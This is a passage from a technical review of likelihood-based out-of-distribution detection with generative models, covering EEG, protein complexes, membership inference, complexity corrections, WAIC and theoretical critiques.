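Electroencephalograms (EEGs) allow a cleaner test than pairs of image datasets. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, each OOD signal is an altered copy of an in-distribution one, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. Bomatter and Gouk trained one flow matching model on recordings from over 2,300 participants at Temple University Hospital and another on recordings from 1,122 participants at Chung-Ang University Hospital. Each input is two seconds from 19 channels at 100 samples per second. That makes 3,800 values, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image.

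To imitate a mismatched sampling rate, they resampled the signals to a higher rate and kept the original number of samples. A model built for 100 Hz signals then receives a slower, smoother signal. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Alteration | Likelihood, Temple | Likelihood, Chung-Ang | Two-sided test, Temple | Two-sided test, Chung-Ang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 125 Hz | 0.369 | 0.286 | 0.559 | 0.587 |
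| Resampling to 150 Hz | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Resampling to 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.056 | 0.816 | 0.906 |
| Low-pass filter at 30 Hz | 0.246 | 0.186 | 0.649 | 0.700 |
| Low-pass filter at 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| High-pass filter at 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.291 | 0.546 | 0.589 |
| Shuffling all channels | 0.823 | 0.879 | 0.726 | 0.819 |

Entropy may explain the reversals. Removing any band of frequencies removes unpredictable variation, so the signal needs a shorter code. Resampling to 200 Hz halves the apparent speed, so activity that reached 50 Hz now stops at 25 Hz. If the emptied part of the spectrum determines the likelihood, the AUROC for resampling should lie between those for low-pass filters at 30 and 15 Hz, and it does in both datasets. The high-pass filter removes slow waves and leaves a signal that may look busier, but it also raises the likelihood. Shuffling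 the channels breaks the relations between them without removing any of the signal, and likelihood detects this change.

The bias also appears among unaltered recordings, where flat segments received the highest likelihoods and high-amplitude artefacts the lowest. The AUROC of raw likelihood on the 200 Hz signals fell as the training set grew.

These errors could matter in a clinic. A classifier that separates normal from abnormal recordings was 80.5 per cent accurate on the Temple test data, but 67.5 per cent accurate when the 200 Hz copies were added. That implies an accuracy of about 54.5 per cent on the copies alone, little better than chance, and a likelihood threshold would miss most of them. The latent-noise test detected them with an AUROC of 0.989. The benchmark did not include S or WAIC.

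### Protein complexes

Graber and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,510 structures of a protein bound to a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug. The model represents each structure by the positions and types of the ligand's atoms and of the surrounding amino acids. They kept seven families of protein binding sites out of the training set to use as OOD data. They computed log-likelihoods by following each structure's path to noise, much as in flow matching.

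Most of the excluded families received lower likelihoods than the training data, although the distributions overlapped considerably. The exception was a set of 475 carbonic anhydrase complexes, which received higher likelihoods than the training data. Their ligands have markedly fewer atoms, and Graber and colleagues attribute the error to complexity bias. Ligand size isn't the only influence on likelihood, since the transporter proteins have by far the largest ligands but received only intermediate likelihoods.

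Likelihood was still informative about the other test sets. Across eight of them, the median log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with the mean error of a separate network that predicts how strongly the ligand binds.

To correct the carbonic anhydrase result, the group added 18 measurements of the path to noise, including how far the path deviates from a direct route, how abruptly its velocity changes, and how strongly nearby points diverge. The idea is that the network's velocities are well determined near the training data and erratic elsewhere. The detector estimates the density of these measurements separately for in-distribution and OOD complexes, and uses the ratio of the two densities as its score. It reached an AUROC of 0.951 on the carbonic anhydrases.

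This evidence is weaker than it looks. Graber and colleagues call the framework unsupervised because the diffusion model needs no labels, but for each excluded family, they fit the OOD density to some of that family's complexes and test on the rest. A detector that has examples of carbonic anhydrases can learn that an unusually high likelihood indicates OOD data, even without the new features. The result therefore doesn't show that using the path would help detect an unknown family of simple complexes.

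The gains also vary. On the transporter proteins, the path-based detector scored 0.639, while a standard anomaly detector scored 0.919. The standard detector used the binding network's internal features and was fitted only to in-distribution data, though the group picked the best of five such detectors for each family.

### Complexity in membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an image was in a model's training set. Rao and Moyer developed one for rectified flows and found that image complexity obscured the signal of membership. They trained each model on half of a dataset and held out the other half.

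Their attack mixes an image with noise and runs the network on the mixture. The network is trained to output the image minus the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the average output over many noise samples should equal the image if the network has memorised it. The attack averages five outputs and measures the squared distance T between that average and the image, which should be smaller for training images. But T is also smaller for plain images. Among CIFAR-10 training images, its correlation with compressed size was 0.60.

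Rao and Moyer divide T by the size of the image's JPEG file. Subtracting the file size would make little sense, since T is a squared error and isn't measured in bits. The AUROC here is the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random held-out one.

| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Training images found at 1% false alarms, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.751 | 0.849 | 3.1% | 27.9% |
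| SVHN | 0.709 | 0.794 | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.764 | 0.930 | 5.3% | 50.0% |

Correcting for complexity is easier here than in OOD detection because training and held-out images come from the same source and are equally complex on average. Dividing by file size therefore removes irrelevant variation without favouring either group. Serrà and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect in a control experiment, where subtracting the compressed size made Glow's training images easier to distinguish from test images. In OOD detection, the two groups usually differ in complexity, so the correction can shift their scores in the wrong direction.

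The gain also depends on other sources of variation. Dividing by file size raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC by only 0.026 when the attack used a single noise sample, presumably because the randomness of that sample still hid the signal.

The choice of compressor matters again. Rao and Moyer first let T grow as a power of file size and fitted the exponent. For JPEG, the exponent was close to 1 on both datasets they compared (1.08 and 1.14), so they could fix it at 1. For PNG, it was 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on TinyImageNet. Even with the fitted exponents, they identified only 12 per cent of TinyImageNet's training images using PNG, compared with 51 per cent using JPEG, at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. JPEG is lossy, so its file size isn't an upper bound on the original image's Kolmogorov complexity, but it was a better measure of difficulty.

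Many high-resolution generators run the flow on codes from a VAE instead of on pixels. Rao and Moyer say the file-size correction does not apply to these models.

### What to use when there is no standard compressor

A developer could round EEG values to whole numbers and run a general-purpose compressor, but the size of the rounding step would affect the result. Halving the step adds about one bit per value to the model's code length for any segment. It adds about the same to the compressed size of an ordinary noisy segment, so S stays about the same. A flat segment still compresses to almost nothing, so its S rises by about one bit per value. How out-of-distribution a flat segment looks therefore depends on the step, and some flat segments are in-distribution.

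For molecules, the number of atoms is an obvious measure of complexity, but it isn't in bits. The developer would have to fit a conversion factor between atoms and log-likelihood, much as Rao and Moyer fitted their exponent. In-distribution data would be enough to fit this factor, but it might not hold for out-of-distribution molecules.

The compressor can also be a trained model. *A Residual Diffusion Model for High Perceptual Quality Codec Augmentation* (2023) cites work that used diffusion models for lossless compression. A trained compressor used as the reference would need broad training data from the same field to avoid failing on the same inputs as the detector. CCLR avoids training a second model, but its reference is trained only on the in-distribution data.

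WAIC needs no compressor, and medical researchers have used it on light spectra from living tissue. In *Out of distribution detection for intra-operative functional imaging*, Adler, Ayala and colleagues (2019) trained five small flows on simulated spectra with eight values each, then tested the ensemble on images of pig organs. Here, a higher score means the input is less like the training data. The most common score was −4.9 for simulated test spectra, 9.3 for organs that the simulation covered, and 34 for the gallbladder, which contains bile that the simulation left out. The score also changed sharply when they switched the light source. They report no AUROC and no comparison with a single network's likelihood, so it is unknown how much the variance contributes.

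Ayala, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral imaging enables contrast agent–free real-time ischemia monitoring in laparoscopic surgery*, used a similar ensemble to detect when a kidney had lost its blood supply. For each of ten patients, they trained the networks during surgery on a few seconds of 16-channel video of the kidney while it still had its normal blood supply. The median AUROC was 1.0 and the mean 0.9, so the few patients without perfect separation must have scored far lower.

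An ensemble was practical here because each network took about 30 seconds to train. Adler and colleagues warn that ensembles become impractical for larger inputs, and that the score's arbitrary units make it hard to set a threshold. The log-likelihood gap that the variance has to overcome is also likely to be much smaller for inputs of 8 or 16 values than the thousands of nats between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An EEG segment has 3,800 values, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* reports training each generative model for up to a million steps. For data of that size, WAIC's poor results on images are a better guide than its success on tissue spectra.

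## Can a correction work without assuming what outliers look like?

The input-complexity score and WAIC are both meant to detect outliers that nobody has described in advance. According to statistical theory, the best test depends on how the outliers are distributed, which limits how well this can work.

Suppose a developer knew both the density of the outliers, q(x), and the density of the training source, p(x). Flagging an input x then adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the detection rate. For a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate, the developer detects the most outliers by flagging inputs in decreasing order of q(x)/p(x) until the limit is reached. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Since the ratio is the best score at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and colleagues note.

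*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example. The training data and the outliers follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the training data peaks at 0, so raw likelihood flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.855. The ratio of outlier density to training density, q/p, rises steadily with x, so it flags only high values and reaches 0.921. A very bad model centred far below 0 would rank the values the same way as the ratio, so it would also reach 0.921. But if the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the bad model would score 0.079, while the perfect one would still score 0.855.

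### The guess behind each score

A reference model stands in for the unknown q, so choosing one amounts to guessing what the outliers look like. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that Bishop interpreted his own rule as assuming a uniform density for the outliers. For 8-bit images, a uniform distribution over pixel space is random noise. Raw likelihood is therefore the right test for noise, which it detects perfectly, but this justification doesn't extend to house numbers.

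The input-complexity score replaces the assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed with the compressor's distribution, in which each bit saved doubles an image's probability. It would be the optimal test if outliers had regularities that PNG can exploit, such as flat areas and repeated rows. Constant-colour images and digits fit this description fairly well, but faces fit it poorly.

WAIC does not fit this scheme. With its sign reversed, so that higher means more foreign, it is −mean(log p) + Var(log p). For this to be the logarithm of a ratio, the outlier density would have to be proportional to e^Var. In the Gaussian toy case from the original WAIC paper, the variance grows with the squared distance from the centre, so e^Var has an infinite total and cannot be normalised into a probability density. For 8-bit images the total is finite, but the implied outlier density is implausible,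 since an image with a variance of 3,600 would be e^3,200 times as probable an outlier as one with a variance of 400. The implied density would also change if log p were measured in bits instead of nats.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object to using densities at all, because an invertible recoding of the inputs can change which ones a density-based detector flags. They argue that whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how someone records it, so a detector with unlimited data should make the same decisions under any such recoding.

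Suppose the training data are single brightness values x between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so bright values are more common. Storing z = x³ instead loses no information, since each z corresponds to one x. The change-of-variables formula gives z a density of 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is higher for dark values. The table compares two values before and after the recoding. The assumed outlier density q is uniform in the original units, and the WAIC ensemble's log-densities have mean log p and variance 0.04 at both points.

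| Score | x = 0.2 | x = 0.8 | More foreign value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, original | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.2 |
| Density, recoded | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Ratio q/p, original | 2.50 | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| Ratio q/p, recoded | 2.50 | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| WAIC score, original | −0.96 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| WAIC score, recoded | 1.16 | −0.22 | 0.8 |

The recoding divides p and q by the same factor, 3x², so their ratio stays the same. In WAIC, it subtracts log(3x²) from every network's log-density. This leaves the variance unchanged but shifts the mean by a different amount at each point, and the ranking reverses. If the developer stored z = x² instead, every value would have density 1, so raw likelihood and the two-sided test would each score them all the same.

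Recodings like this occur in practice. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and converting it to physical light intensity means raising each value to a power of about 2.2. For images with 3,072 values, this conversion increases the log-density of a uniformly dark image (every value 0.2) by about 5,100 nats relative to a uniformly bright one (every value 0.8). That is more than twice the average log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 Glow experiment.

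Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any strictly positive density, stretching a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This also affects tests on a flow's latent vectors, because applying such a swap to the latent space of a perfect flow gives another perfect flow, which may place the same image at a different distance from the centre.

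The objection is weaker for models of whole-number pixel values. PixelCNN++ gives each image a probability, and relabelling the images does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN++ also ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN the wrong way round, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole cause. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, but argue that the choice of how to discretize inputs is just as arbitrary.

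The input-complexity score also depends partly on how the images are encoded. Recoding the images leaves a ratio of densities unchanged only if both densities are converted to the new encoding. If a developer instead recodes the images and runs PNG on the new files, the file sizes change, and so does the guess about what outliers look like.

### No score detects every source

Zhang and colleagues prove that essentially any score computed from a single input does no better than chance on some outlier source, even with a perfect model of the training data. The proof moves probability among inputs with equal scores. For example, a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6. A single roll of a loaded die that always shows six has the same likelihood as any other roll, so likelihood cannot detect the loaded die. A rule that flags sixes would detect it but would miss a die that always shows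 one.

For the input-complexity score, such a source could repeat a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs whose scores have the usual spread. Few developers will encounter that source, and the theorem does not imply that a score must fail on the outliers they do encounter. But it does mean that one score can be called better than another only for a stated family of outliers. Zhang and colleagues apply this to likelihood ratios, since each ratio is optimal for its own assumed outliers but worse at detecting others.

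### Training the reference model

If every reference is a guess about what outliers look like, a trained network may be a better guess than a file format. Ren and colleagues train a second network on randomly corrupted copies of the training data, which in effect assumes that outliers resemble training data with its meaningful patterns scrambled. The background cancels in the ratio of the two networks' likelihoods only if both networks model it equally well.

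The group developed the method for bacterial DNA, where raw likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new. On classes of bacteria discovered after 2016, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The group chose the corruption rate using classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, a realistic substitute for unknown outliers. However, Choi, Yoon and colleagues report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain OOD datasets.

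Schirrmeister and colleagues assume that outliers are other natural images. They train a Glow model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, then fine-tune a copy on the in-distribution data and compare the likelihoods the two models give an image. The method requires a large, general dataset from the same domain. The table gives AUROCs for Glow, averaged over three training runs. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

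| Trained on → tested on | Raw likelihood | PNG reference | General-image reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 |
| Average of all nine pairs | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 |

The general-image reference improves on raw likelihood in all nine pairs, whereas PNG does worse than raw likelihood in four. On SVHN→CIFAR-10, PNG lowers the AUROC by almost as much as it did with flow matching, where the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.729, so the problem is not limited to one kind of model.

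Schirrmeister and colleagues also found a score that needs no reference. Their Glow outputs its latent vector in three parts, and the last carries most of the information about overall shape. The likelihood contribution of this part alone scores 0.929 on CIFAR-10→SVHN. This score also assumes that outliers differ in shape and not just in fine detail.

### Refitting the model to the test input

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, compare a VAE with a version of itself adjusted to the image under test. A VAE has an encoder, which proposes hidden codes for an image, and a decoder, which turns codes into images. The method works as follows:

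1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and train the encoder further on this one image, to raise the lower bound on its log-likelihood.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

A large gain marks the image as out-of-distribution. The encoder should already be close to its best on in-distribution images, so training it further on one of them gains little. Refitting the whole network would not work, because the network could memorise any single image.

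Xiao and colleagues describe the gain as a log-likelihood ratio. However, the model's true likelihood depends only on the decoder, which stays fixed. The gain comes from tightening the bound on that likelihood, so it measures how badly the encoder handled the image. The method assumes that encoders handle outliers badly. It needs no outliers and no second dataset, but it has to run an optimisation for every image it checks.

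It raised the AUROC from 0.161 to 0.876 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and from 0.165 to 0.999 on FashionMNIST→MNIST. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares it with the other corrections on a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. The last column gives results for a variant that Xiao and colleagues also propose, which adjusts the distribution over codes directly instead of retraining the encoder.

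| OOD images | Raw likelihood | Input-complexity score | Ren and colleagues' ratio | Regret, encoder | Regret, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.864 | 0.961 | 0.589 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.620 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.751 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.691 |
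| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The input-complexity score corrects the result on MNIST but no longer detects LSUN and noise perfectly. It averages 0.80 over the eight datasets compared, below the 0.85 of raw likelihood. The failure on noise is odd, because every combination of model and compressor in the original tests scored 1.000 on noise. Regret with a retrained encoder is the most consistent method, scoring at least 0.95 on every dataset, but its performance depends heavily on which part of the model is refit.

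### Adding local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues keep the likelihood and add a second measurement. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the local intrinsic dimension around an image, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the image can vary and stay plausible under the model. A very thin region can have high density but too little volume for the model to generate images from it, as is also true of the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The method therefore flags images with high likelihood and low local dimension.

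The method needs no outliers or second network, but computing a flow's local dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives between image and latent vector, which has over nine million entries for a 32×32 colour image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this computation feasible for Glow but prohibitive for flow matching. The method also assumes that outliers lie in thin regions and in-distribution images do not, which may not hold for a plain in-distribution image such as an aeroplane in a clear sky.

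### The 2025 critique

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors do not measure what their users want to know. They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish those two, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat. They extend the argument to generative models, which estimate p(x), whereas the user wants the probability that x is an outlier. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio between the outlier density and p(x), so p(x) alone does not determine it.

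They also argue that a model can be too detailed for the task. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that learns the breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Every dog then has 1/100 the likelihood of every cat and looks more like an outlier, though both are in-distribution. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should model only the features that matter to its user, and that someone has to choose those features.

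Testing for typicality involves a similar choice, because the result depends on which statistic is measured. In a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian, a point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at exactly the typical distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations above the expected value of 0.

Their experiments show that fitting the training data better does not reliably improve detection. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst likelihoods detected outliers poorly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as likelihoods improved.

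They also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, using its error in predicting noise as an approximation to the likelihood bound. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed very badly on Describable Textures, which contains patterns such as stripes. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. The local structure it learned from photographs evidently carries over to textures. Because the experiment used no correction, it is evidence against raw likelihood but doesn't show whether a ratio would have detected the textures.

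The critique bears on WAIC more directly. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, although outliers do not cease to exist. They trained a classifier's last layer on growing amounts of data, and detection based on its uncertainty got worse. If the networks in a WAIC ensemble converged in the same way, the variance would vanish and leave only raw likelihood. (More data need not have this effect on images unlike any in the training set, where nothing forces the networks to agree.)

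### What defenders can reply

The critique recommends a ratio, and the input-complexity score is one. Its numerator may be a poor guess at what outliers look like, but the guess is explicit, and a developer can replace it. A ratio can also help in the example of the dogs and cats. A reference model trained on general animal photographs would also spread its probability over many dog breeds and few cat breeds, so much of the factor of 100 would cancel.

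The strongest defence of likelihood itself is that an accurate p(x) is enough to detect outliers if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the two sources share no images. A perfect model then gives every outlier a density of zero, so the ratio of the guessed outlier density to p(x) is infinite for any guess that gives the outlier a positive density. Changing the coordinates does not alter this, because no invertible recoding can turn a zero density into a positive one.

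Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, so they doubt that real sources are ever completely separate. In practice, trained models also spread some density over all of pixel space, so the zero densities that the defence depends on never occur.

The results of Schirrmeister and colleagues provide a more practical defence. A single broad guess about what outliers look like improved detection on all nine of their dataset pairs, even though it didn't exactly describe any of the outlier datasets. But all nine pairs consist of natural photographs, the kind of image the guess covers.
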